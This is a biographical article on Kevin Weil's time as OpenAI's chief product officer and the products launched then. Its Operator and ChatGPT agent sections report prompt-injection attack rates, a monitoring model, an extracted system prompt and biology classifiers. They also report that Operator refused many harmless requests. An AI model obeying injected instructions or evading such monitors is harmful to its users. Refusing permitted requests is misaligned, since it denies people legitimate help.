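# Kevin Weil as OpenAI's chief product officer, 2024 to 2025

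## The job, from appointment to handover

Kevin Weil is a technology executive who was chief product officer of OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that had about 700 million users by the end of his time in the post. ChatGPT runs on trained AI systems called models, such as GPT-5, which most people use through ChatGPT. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API, which lets outside developers build them into their own software. Some of its newer products are agents, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, instead of only answering a question.

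OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. On the podcast Moonshots (2025), Weil said that one of the company's tests for AGI is whether AI can do economically valuable tasks, such as the things a doctor, lawyer or banker does all day. He also said that OpenAI pursues its mission of making AGI benefit everyone by putting AI into people's hands. On that view, the products are part of the mission as well as a source of revenue, so the chief product officer's job is larger than the title suggests.

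### From physics to product management

Weil summarized his career for a room of startup founders in DECODE's *How to Build Viral Products* (2025). He was working on a physics doctorate at Stanford and expected to be a professor for the rest of his life. Then he met his wife, who had worked at startups through college, and he realized that he could write code and ship it to a million people the next day, whereas in physics he might make one contribution in 40 years. The first startups he worked for failed. He joined Twitter as an engineer when it had about 40 people and became its head of product after about seven years. He went on to run product at Instagram, then helped create Libra, Facebook's cryptocurrency project, which he said "also didn't work". Immediately before joining OpenAI, he was president of Planet Labs, whose satellites photograph the whole Earth every day.

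That is a lot of practice with consumer products and very large audiences, and none in AI research.

Weil was friendly with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and told Moonshots that he used to call him whenever he was thinking of changing jobs. When Weil called some years earlier, before joining Planet Labs, Altman introduced him to nuclear fusion companies, and he nearly joined one. On a later call, Altman suggested OpenAI. Weil met a couple of people there and, as he tells it, was ready to work for free.

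OpenAI (2024) announced the appointment on 10 June 2024, along with that of Sarah Friar as chief financial officer. Weil was to lead a product team that would apply the company's research to products and services for consumers, developers and businesses. The post was new, as The Verge Today's *OpenAI adds two new executives* noted. In a statement, Weil praised the product team for setting the pace in innovation and "thoughtful deployment", and said he was thrilled to join "as we continue to safely and responsibly build towards AGI". New executives often make such statements, but this one came a few weeks after Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety.

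The compliment to the existing team was fair. Before Weil arrived, OpenAI had reached hundreds of millions of consumers and millions of developers without a chief product officer.

### What the job covered

In August 2025, about two weeks before Weil left the post, a Moonshots host asked him whether the chief product officer's job covered all of OpenAI's work, from pure research through product features to data centres. Weil said it covered only the products that people use and the API. Mark Chen led research, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, led data centres, infrastructure and scaling. "We divide and conquer," Weil said, though the transcript is machine-made and at one point gives his name as "Kevin Wheel", so the exact wording may be a little off. His description fits the end of his tenure but may not fit the beginning as well.

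Product and research work overlapped. Weil put the research staff at a few hundred people and said their work ranged from academic research that might not be released for a while to further training of existing models to make them good at things customers cared about. He said the best products came from a loop in which researchers built a capability, the product side made it usable, and user feedback helped improve the model. His examples were OpenAI's agent functions and deep research, a ChatGPT feature that researches a question at length.

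In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), published on 24 March, Altman announced an expanded role for Chen as chief research officer and charged him with tightly integrating research and product development, so that research would turn faster into "products people love". OpenAI had given Weil a similar remit nine months before. Both executives now had written responsibility for getting research into products, so it is hard for an outsider to divide the credit for something like deep research between them.

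Other limits on Weil's job were clearer. In the same March update, Altman put Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in charge of business strategy, key partnerships and day-to-day operations. That included international expansion and the relationships with Microsoft and Apple, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025). Safety was also outside Weil's organisation. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman wrote that Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to him. When the Moonshots hosts asked Weil if he had scripted the GPT-5 launch event, he said that an in-house team had put it together.

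Two other people did much of the daily work in the product organisation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was part of Weil's team. Srinivas Narayanan, the vice president of engineering, worked alongside Weil rather than under him. Altman set out this arrangement in a note in September 2024, after Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and two other executives resigned. Telangana Today's *Three top executives, including CTO Mira Murati, depart OpenAI under Sam Altman* (2024) quoted the note, which said that Weil and Narayanan would "continue to lead the Applied team", the part of the company that built products, and that each would report to Altman.

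Altman added in that note that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical side of OpenAI and now looked forward to spending most of his time on its technical and product parts. Weil had the benefit of a direct line to the chief executive, but Altman also intended to be closely involved in Weil's area.

According to Weil's speaker biography for Webex's *Discovery & AI*, he "led the teams" that turned models into ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and the API. This is accurate enough, though Narayanan also led them. The description places Weil one level above the person who ran ChatGPT and at the same level as the person whose engineers built it.

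### Fidji Simo's arrival

On 7 May 2025 Altman told staff that Fidji Simo would join as chief executive of Applications, a new position reporting to him. He wrote that he had planned to announce this a few weeks later but did so early because of a leak. Simo was running Instacart, the grocery delivery company, and had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. She had also headed the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021 (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). Applications would bring together under one leader the existing business and operations staff "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world".

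That phrase could have described Weil's job, but Altman did not mention him in the message. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Simo's responsibilities would include finance and product development. By August, The Verge's newsletter, in a copy on techyes, had listed Weil, Narayanan, Lightcap and Friar among the people Simo would probably oversee, along with the heads of marketing, policy, legal and human resources, but said OpenAI had not settled the reporting lines. Altman would keep Brockman, Chen, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of consumer hardware and safety.

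The change put a new layer of management between Weil and Altman. Simo, who filled it, had much like Weil spent years running consumer products at Facebook's scale. She started in mid-August, and on 2 September Weil announced that he was leaving the product job. If he did report to her as product chief, it was for about three weeks.

### The handover of September 2025

After nearly 15 months in charge of OpenAI's products, Weil announced his new role in a thread on X. He was starting OpenAI for Science, a group within the company that aimed to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform to speed up discovery (Weil, 2025). He planned to hire a small team of academics who were leaders in their fields, good at explaining science and "completely AI-pilled", and to pair them with OpenAI researchers. At the same time, he would join the synthetic data team, which works on machine-generated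 training data, as an AI researcher under Sébastien Bubeck "to learn the craft". He thanked Bubeck's team for being willing to mentor him.

OpenAI published its own post on the leadership changes that day, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). Raji was the founder of Statsig, which made tools for testing product changes on users. He would head product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex and report to Simo. OpenAI did not mention Weil or name a new chief product officer in the post.

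Weil's duties went to several people. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group*, Turley and the rest of Weil's product team would report to Simo, while Narayanan would work under Lightcap as chief technology officer for business applications, covering enterprise and government products. Narayanan seems to have taken the API too, since The Decoder described him the following spring as head of the API engineering team. If so, the products and the API, the two halves of the job as Weil had defined it, ended up under different managers. Weil became a vice president. Simo was in effect his successor, with a bigger title and a much wider brief, and neither announcement named a new chief product officer.

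Explaining the move in the thread, Weil wrote that GPT-5 had crossed a threshold in science, and he offered four examples. GPT-5 Pro had improved a bound in one of Bubeck's mathematics papers by 50 per cent after 17 minutes of thinking. GPT-5 had outlined proofs and suggested extensions for a paper on quantum field theory. A custom model, in work with the company Retro Biosciences, had designed better variants of proteins important in stem-cell research. The biologist Derya Unutmaz kept posting cases in which AI had sped up his research. The protein example does not really support the claim about GPT-5, since Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whose post Weil attached, said the result was several months old and came from a small model of an earlier type. The mathematics example came from Bubeck, Weil's colleague and new mentor. The examples are thin evidence of a threshold, though they do show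 what had caught Weil's attention.

He also gave a personal reason. He had gone to graduate school to become a high-energy physics researcher but left for startups, and now he could combine the two. Three months later, at the DECODE event, he said that if AI could deliver the next 25 years of scientific discovery in five, "maybe we'll have an even bigger impact" than by building ChatGPT.

Press accounts reported the move alongside Simo's arrival. PYMNTS called it part of "a significant management shuffle" and noted that it came as she took over the public-facing products, which left Weil free for other work. The reorganisation may have pushed him out of the role, since a chief executive of Applications with a strong product background had little obvious need for a chief product officer between herself and the head of ChatGPT, but this is an inference from the timing and the organisation chart.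 Weil's own account was more positive. He wrote that he was able to leave because the product and design leaders were so good and now had Simo as well, and that the products were "in great hands".

The two readings could both be true, since Simo's arrival may have shrunk the job and also made it possible to leave. Weil's unfinished physics career, his near move into fusion and what he did next all support his stated motive.

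### Afterwards

OpenAI for Science lasted less than eight months under him. Its main product was Prism, a workspace for writing scientific papers in LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use. He presented it in January in Latent Space's *Prism* (2026). On 17 April 2026 he announced that he was leaving OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported. OpenAI split his group among its other research teams and moved Prism to the Codex team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. A spokesperson described the change to Quartz and other outlets as folding the science work into the groups that build models, products and infrastructure. Narayanan left at the same time, and Simo was already on medical leave.

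By August Weil was seeking at least $150 million for a science startup, according to Sunil (2026) in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*. The company, Warp Sciences, launched on 22 October with $215 million and a valuation of $865 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. It is building an automated laboratory in the United States to make and test the many variants of a promising drug molecule, work that drugmakers have long sent to Chinese contractors. Friar, whose hiring OpenAI announced together with Weil's, is one of the investors. Weil said he started the company because AI had not yet changed this field as it had changed software engineering and mathematics, since so much of the knowledge comes from experiments and "the models need to see that data".

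## The products launched during his tenure

In June 2025 Weil described ChatGPT as changing from a product that answers questions into one that does tasks for people. The launches during his tenure fit that description fairly well. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI worked on ChatGPT's answers, adding live web results and more natural speech. It released its first agents in early 2025 and had built them into ChatGPT by July. The change was still incomplete when Weil left the post. In August he told Moonshots that ChatGPT was "a pretty reactive product" because people still had to go to it and ask for something. He imagined a version that would work for its users while they slept.

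### Voice and search

Advanced voice, which reached most paying customers in the last week of September 2024, lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The older voice mode used one model to turn speech into text, a second to write a reply, and a third to read it out. This lost the speaker's tone of voice and caused long pauses. Advanced voice runs on GPT-4o, a single model that takes in and produces speech directly. Users could choose from nine voices, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*, though the feature was not yet available in the European Union, the United Kingdom and a few other European countries.

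OpenAI announced ChatGPT's Advanced Voice feature at its Spring Update event, the month before it hired Weil, and a small group of subscribers began testing it in July, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Advanced Voice feature is finally rolling out*. Weil can only have been involved in its release, which was delayed.

ChatGPT search followed on 31 October. ChatGPT could already look things up on the web, but OpenAI presented the new feature as a much better way to do it. ChatGPT searches the web when a question calls for current information, such as a sports score or a share price, or when the user clicks an icon. The results come from outside search companies and from publishers and data providers that work with OpenAI. ChatGPT writes an answer with links, and a sidebar lists the sources.

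ChatGPT search used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of one kind of task. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), some of the training material came from o1-preview, an early release of the company's first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI's later agents depended on them.

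The credits at the end of the search announcement list Weil as one of ten people under "Supporting Leadership". Murati is also listed there, though she had resigned the month before, so the heading evidently covers anyone who had overseen the work at some stage. The credit places Weil in the chain of command for search but doesn't show what he decided.

### Operator and a table for two

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview", its term for an unfinished product. Only American customers on the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had shown a similar tool the previous October.

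Operator uses a website much as a person does, so the website's owner does not have to build a special connection for it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop that starts with a screenshot of a web browser running on a remote computer. The model uses that screenshot, earlier ones and its own past actions to work out in text what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats until the model judges that the task is finished or that the user has to step in.

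At Operator's launch, Yash Kumar of OpenAI sat next to Altman, typed "Book me a table for two at Beretta tonight. At 7pm", and took his hands off the computer (10 Minutes News for Hoteliers, 2025). Operator opened the website of OpenTable, a reservation service, and searched for the restaurant in San Francisco, the user's default location, listing each action as it went. No table was free at seven, so it offered 7:45 and asked whether to book. After getting a yes, it prepared the reservation and asked again before completing it. By then someone else had taken the slot, so Operator suggested other times and booked one of those. The whole task took less than a minute, according to Skift's *ChatGPT Can Now Book Restaurants and Events on Its Own*.

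Operator asked the first time because the restaurant could not offer the time the user wanted, and the second time because OpenAI had instructed it to. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the instructions, which another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had extracted. The instructions required Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, including appointments, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

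Operator would have handed control of the browser to the user if OpenTable had required a password or a credit card. In the same demonstration, it found basketball tickets on StubHub, but the user had to log in to buy them. Operator takes no screenshots of what the user types during such a handover. It also returns control when it encounters a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) or gets stuck. On email and financial sites, it works only under the user's supervision and pauses if the user goes idle or leaves the page.

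OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's safety tests and safeguards, describes a trial of the model on 100 typical tasks with the safeguards off. The model made 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo within a few minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. In a separate test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have.

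A harder problem was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to try to make an agent follow them instead of its user. OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model was susceptible in 62 per cent of them without defences and in 23 per cent after training. OpenAI added a second model that watches the screen and pauses Operator if it detects an attack. This second model caught 99 per cent of 77 attempts from test sessions and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. These are good results, but they are for known attacks, which are easier to stop than new ones. ITPro reported that OpenAI later described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

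Operator's caution led it to refuse more harmless requests than GPT-4o. It scored 55 per cent on a test of how often a model avoids such refusals, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

Operator was also much worse than people at using a computer. It completed 38.1 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of general computer use, compared with 22 per cent for the best earlier system and 72.4 per cent for people. In OpenAI's own trials, it put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable house on a property site in three of ten. It found a concert hall for hire in three of ten attempts when the request was vague, and in eight of ten when the user explained which filters to click.

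Weil's role in Operator is unclear. Kumar gave the demonstration, and the leadership credits in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) list nine people, not including Weil. The credits also omit Narayanan and Turley, so his absence is only weak evidence that he wasn't involved.

### Deep research

Deep research, which came out ten days later, is an agent that writes research reports. A user asks for one, such as a comparison of rival companies or advice on which bicycle to buy, and receives it 5 to 30 minutes later. To produce it, a reasoning model plans a search, reads web pages and PDFs, and changes course when it finds something unexpected or reaches a dead end. It can also run calculations and draw graphs. The report cites specific passages in its sources so that readers can check them.

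According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), deep research ran on a version of o3, which was then unreleased. OpenAI trained the model on hard browsing tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success, and guided the work with evals, or structured tests of a particular skill. The model scored 26.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1 per cent for o1. The comparison is uneven because deep research could browse the web and run code during the test. OpenAI warned that the product could still make up facts, mistake rumours for authoritative information and fail to convey how uncertain it was. OpenAI released deep research to Pro customers without a system card and promised to publish one when it widened access.

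Deep research is the agent launch in which Weil is most visible. Days before the release, he demonstrated it to lawmakers and officials on Capitol Hill. He asked it for a briefing on Albert Einstein for an imaginary Senate aide, who was preparing for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The report included five questions a senator could ask the nominee. Weil told the audience that the tool could do research that would take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days", according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*. Axios' *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players* (2025) carried a photograph of him with Altman in Washington on 30 January, presumably on the same trip. Presenting the product to people who might one day regulate it is not evidence that he designed it, and the leadership credits for deep research name Turley,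 not Weil.

### ChatGPT agent

Over the next few months OpenAI released more of the parts that agents need. In March it released developer tools for building agents and gave selected customers access to the model behind Operator. In May it launched Codex, an agent that works on a customer's own code, and moved Operator to a model based on o3 (OpenAI, 2025). In June it added connectors, which let ChatGPT draw on a user's accounts on services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

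On 17 July OpenAI put most of this together in ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that users had been giving Operator jobs better suited to deep research. Operator could not write a long analysis, and deep research could not click through a website or get past a login page. The new agent can do both from an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. It has a virtual computer with a visual browser like Operator's, a simpler text browser for reading, and a terminal for running code. To brief someone on the week's client meetings, it can read the calendar through a connector, look up news about each client and turn the results into slides. The user can interrupt it at any point to change the instructions or take over the browser.

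At launch, ChatGPT agent scored well above the earlier agents. It got 41.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and 68.9 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where it beat deep research by about 17 points. It was weaker at editing spreadsheets, scoring 45.5 per cent against 71.3 per cent for people. On an internal benchmark of professional work, the closest of these tests to the one for AGI that Weil cited, experts judged the agent's output as good as or better than a skilled person's in roughly half of the cases. That figure should be treated with some caution because OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the test. These scores are now out of date. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved.

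ChatGPT agent kept Operator's confirmations, handovers and supervised browsing. OpenAI also tightly limited what the agent's terminal could fetch from the internet, and switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal stored information about the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that, in tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91 per cent of all actions that required it.

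On some measures, however, the new agent was less safe than the o3 version of Operator that it replaced. It resisted 67 per cent of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data, compared with 75 per cent for Operator. It refused 89 per cent of high-stakes financial requests, such as account transfers, compared with 98 per cent for Operator. The attack figures are for the model without the monitors around it, and some loss of safety may be unavoidable in a more capable tool. But the new agent also had access to more of its users' data, and OpenAI acknowledged that its overall risk was higher.

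The other new safeguards dealt with biology. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which defines a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. In January OpenAI had rated Operator "Low", after it succeeded at only 1 per cent of a set of laboratory-related tasks. Six months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High". It described the rating as precautionary and had no definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold. It reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could add up to a large one.

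Outside testing partly supported that decision. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the agent ten difficult questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Other experts found that it still made errors of detail that could delay a would-be attacker by months.

The rating triggered extra protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed instructions that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biology and passes anything it finds to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related material, and the slower model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI also bans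 users who try to get around the system, and in extreme cases may report them to the police.

### GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025, was the last big release of Weil's time as product chief. Before then, ChatGPT users had to choose from a confusing menu of models, some quick and some slow. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes the replacement as a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router's choice depends on the type of conversation, how complex the question is, whether the answer will need tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on evidence such as how often users switch models by hand. People who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models.

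The router design was temporary, since OpenAI planned to merge everything into one model. Developers could bypass the router by calling the reasoning model directly through the API. That model received a precautionary "High" rating for biology.

Weil discussed GPT-5 at length on Moonshots, about two weeks after a launch that had drawn both excitement and complaints. He said OpenAI had worked hard on health because people were constantly asking ChatGPT about symptoms and diagnoses. He said the model could also follow complicated instructions and use many tools in a row "without losing the plot", which mattered more to developers building agents than to people chatting. That ability makes GPT-5 part of the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, though most users would have noticed the router first. Weil said "we" throughout and did not claim any feature as his own. He had not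 scripted the launch presentation, and said only that there had been too much to fit into the usual 20-minute livestream.

### From paid plans to free ones

Weil told Moonshots that OpenAI starts a feature on a paid plan, either Pro or the $20-a-month Plus plan, with the goal of making it free. He gave deep research as an example. He said this was the reverse of what he had seen at every other company, where a feature starts out free and later moves behind a paywall.

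| Product | First release | Free users |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 31 October 2024, paid plans | 16 December 2024 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025, Pro plan | 24 April 2025, five queries a month |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025, paid plans | Not at launch |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025, free and paid plans | From launch, with lower limits |

Deep research quickly followed the path he described. Plus customers got it on 25 February, and free users got it less than three months after the first release. But Weil overstated the free allowance when he said users could do "a bunch of deep research every month". They got five queries a month, compared with 25 for Plus customers and 250 for Pro customers. OpenAI could offer even that only because it had built a cheaper, lightweight version on a smaller model, o4-mini.

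Search fits the pattern better, since people could use it without an account from February 2025. GPT-5 had no paid-only stage, and free users could try its reasoning model from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet*. Weil said the launch brought one of the company's biggest rounds of upgrades to Plus, so free access did not seem to hurt sales.

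The main constraint was computing power. Weil said OpenAI's chips were "completely maxed out" at all times, and that new ones could be used to bring a Pro feature to Plus or free users, among other things. He also expected the most expensive features to always require a paid plan. ChatGPT agent was one such feature when it launched, with a limit of 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on Plus. In India, OpenAI had just introduced a heavily discounted plan with about ten times the usage that free users got.

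## How Weil said OpenAI builds products

Weil gave his fullest account of how OpenAI works in April 2025 on Lenny's Podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's show about product management. He started from how fast the technology changes. In his earlier jobs, he had known what technology he was building on, and a database might improve by 5 per cent in two years. At OpenAI, he said, computers could do something new every two months, and "you need to completely think differently about what you're doing", according to the transcript in Metacast's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* (2025). Most of his advice on testing, planning and staffing follows from that claim.

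### New abilities every two months

The claim is hard to check directly because nobody counts new abilities. But Weil also said OpenAI expected a better model every two months, and release dates are a fair test of that. The main advances of his tenure came from reasoning models.

| Model | Released | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
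| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 57 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |

The average gap is 82 days, or 2.7 months, and only o3-mini came out within two months of the model before it. Since o3-mini was a smaller, cheaper model, it may not count as a new ability. Without it, the average rises to 110 days, or about 3.6 months.

Weil seems to have meant "two months" as a figure of speech. He had already used the phrase in autumn 2024, when OpenAI had released only the first previews of its reasoning models, in a discussion with Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who had become Anthropic's chief product officer. Recall's *A conversation with Kevin Weil (OpenAI CPO), Mike Krieger (Anthropic CPO)* (2024) summarises the discussion.

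Later in the April interview, Weil was more careful, saying that new reasoning models came every three months, "maybe four", compared with six to nine months between GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The release dates support his figure for reasoning models but not the one for the earlier models. GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months for two steps, so the pace had picked up by more than he said. OpenAI also launched other products, including an image generator the week he recorded the interview, and counting those would bring the pace closer to two months.

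The difference hardly matters for planning. With a new reasoning model arriving about once a quarter, a three-month plan would usually be out of date before it ended.

### Evals and reliability

Ordinary software does the same thing every time. "If your database works once, it works every time," Weil said. A language model accepts vague requests, words its answers differently each time, and may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. So before deciding what to build, a product team needs to know how often the model succeeds at the exact task the product involves. Weil said a model that is right 60 per cent of the time calls for a very different product from one that is right 95 or 99.5 per cent of the time.

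Those numbers come from evals. Weil compared them to a quiz, or to the tests in a calculus course, and said there were evals for creative writing, graduate-level science and competitive coding. He had argued in the 2024 discussion that writing them would become a core skill for product managers. General benchmarks don't help a company with a narrow task much, and most of the world's data is held inside companies and governments, so models have not been trained on it. Someone who understands the task has to write down what a good answer looks like.

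Krieger agreed and had acted on the idea at Anthropic. According to Recall, the company's job interviews included an exercise in turning a "crappy eval" into a good one, and it ran a boot camp to teach its product managers the skill. Krieger's agreement with Weil is more telling because they were competitors, although both had come from Instagram and may have shared some habits of thought. They also discussed how a model sometimes fails an eval because the grading is wrong, and how even the best-regarded evals had needed correction.

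A model that is right 60 per cent of the time can still be useful if a person checks its work. One example from the discussion was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It launched with an imperfect model, but a partly correct suggestion still saved typing because the programmer could fix the rest.

Errors matter more with agents because they add up over the steps of a task. For example (the calculation is not Weil's), if an agent must get ten steps right in a row, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of success, its chance of finishing the task is about 60 per cent. At 99.5 per cent per step, the chance is about 95 per cent, and at 60 per cent per step, it is under 1 per cent.

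In practice, steps are rarely independent. If the agent noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, its success rate per step would in effect rise from 95 to 97.5 per cent, and it would finish about 78 per cent of its tasks. But an early error, such as the wrong date for a booking, can spoil every step after it. Operator's confirmations are useful because they let a person catch a mistake before the step that is hardest to undo.

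### How OpenAI built deep research

Weil's main example of evals in use was deep research. He said the team designed the evals while it was still working out what the product should be. It began with what he called hero use cases, each pairing a question that users should be able to ask with an excellent answer. The team turned these into evals, then fine-tuned the model and reran them to see whether the model had improved, a process known as hill climbing. When the scores kept rising, Weil said, "you start saying, OK, I think we have a product here."

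Weil described fine-tuning as showing the model a thousand or ten thousand problems, each with a good answer. This simplifies how OpenAI trained deep research, which involved reinforcement learning. A well-known problem with fine-tuning is that if a team trains a model on its test questions, the scores will rise even if the model has only memorised the answers. Weil did not explain how OpenAI kept training and test questions separate.

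Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described similar work on ChatGPT as a whole in Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley*, recorded the day before GPT-5 launched. "The model is the product," he said, so OpenAI had to improve it as it would any other product, by finding out what people were trying to do and making the model better at it. He estimated that about a third of the improvement in how many users kept coming back came from this work, another third from new capabilities that needed research, such as search, and the rest from ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in.

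Turley put less weight on test scores than Weil did, at least where the public was concerned. He said most people ignored evaluations and judged a model by how it felt to use.

### Several models on one job

OpenAI also combined models. Weil said the company might use 20 calls to different models to handle ten problems, with some models fine-tuned for one job and some chosen because they were fast or cheap. He thought too many companies gave one general model a broad problem when they should have broken the problem into parts.

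His example was OpenAI's own customer support. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, and Weil guessed that OpenAI had 30 or 40 support staff. Models answered most questions from an internal knowledge base. When a model was not confident, it drafted a reply for a person to check, and the person's answer became training data. A reasoning model handled questions where a short delay did not matter, and GPT-4o mini, a small, fast model, did simple checks.

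Weil compared this to a company, whose employees have been "fine-tuned" by their education and careers and do better together than alone. He often asked what a person would do in the model's place. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, users had to wait perhaps 20 seconds for an answer, which is a long time to stare at a screen but too short to do something else. Someone who is asked a hard question wouldn't sit in silence or recite every thought, so OpenAI showed brief headings while the model worked. Then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that displayed its full reasoning, and people liked it. OpenAI then moved partway toward that, showing summaries of a sentence or two.

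Weil also used the comparison with people to defend chat as an interface, since people can make almost any request in conversation. Turley only partly agreed. He expected natural language to last but found turn-by-turn chat "really limiting", and said OpenAI had originally chosen it because it was the simplest thing to ship.

### Building at the edge of what models can do

Weil's best-known advice to developers was to build products that the current model could only just support. If a product barely works, he said, "keep going because you're doing something right". He expected a better model to make it work well in a couple of months. He called this approach "model maximalism". It also meant spending little time on scaffolding, the extra software developers put around a model to make up for its weaknesses, since the next model would probably fix many of those weaknesses.

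The ten-step illustration helps to explain why this can work. If a new model raises reliability from 95 to 99.5 per cent per step, a product that failed two times in five now fails one time in 20, with no change to its design. Lower cost can have the same effect. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, has a test in which a model builds him a personalised news site each day. He reported in *Small Models Have Arrived* (2026) that one edition had cost about a dollar with earlier models, too much for a consumer product, but about ten cents with a new small model from OpenAI.

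Weil allowed one exception, saying that OpenAI did sometimes build scaffolding because there are "kinds of errors that you just don't want to make". *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, a summary of the interview from Lenny's Podcast, describes these errors as catastrophic or safety-critical failures, which is narrower than what he said. OpenAI's products suggest the exception was fairly broad, since most of the mistakes that Operator's safeguards prevented would have been costly or embarrassing but not catastrophic.

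This approach is risky because the improvement may not come, or may come too late for a company that needs revenue. Rachitsky supported Weil with the example of StackBlitz, which makes the coding tool Bolt, but the example also shows the risk. StackBlitz had worked on its technology for seven years and was failing until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Podcast listeners are also less likely to hear from developers who waited for a model that never arrived.

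A developer outside OpenAI also cannot easily tell which weaknesses will disappear. Some, such as prompt injection, have persisted. A team inside OpenAI can at least ask the researchers what is coming, but Weil told Moonshots in August that the company did not always know what its next model would be good at.

French-Owen raised a related concern in February 2025, while he was still at the company. He wrote that most AI products impressed people as demos but did not get past that stage, and that the few that reached a wide audience did so mainly because they were not "flakey". That August, after leaving, he attributed much of the appeal of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to the tools, memory and prompts around the model. Weil's advice is safest when developers apply it only to patches for a model's weaknesses, because good design around a model can stay valuable when the model improves.

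OpenAI took the same gamble with Codex, which French-Owen helped to build. The team designed it to work alone on a task and return with finished code, although in mid-2025 the models could work for minutes at a time and "not yet hours". About a year later he found that OpenAI's newer models stayed coherent on long-running tasks, so the improvement came, but it took longer than two months. OpenAI kept giving the advice after Weil left the product job. In February 2026 Sherwin Wu, who led engineering for the API, warned that "models will eat your scaffolding for breakfast", according to StationLM's *Get every episode of Lenny's Podcast*.

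### Teams, plans and reviews

OpenAI was mainly a research company when it released ChatGPT. Weil said that if researchers finished a model before handing it to the product staff, those staff would be little better off than outside customers of the API. He wanted engineers, designers, researchers and product managers to work as a single team from the start. He said OpenAI was new to working this way but had improved over the previous six months, and that every product now began with such a team.

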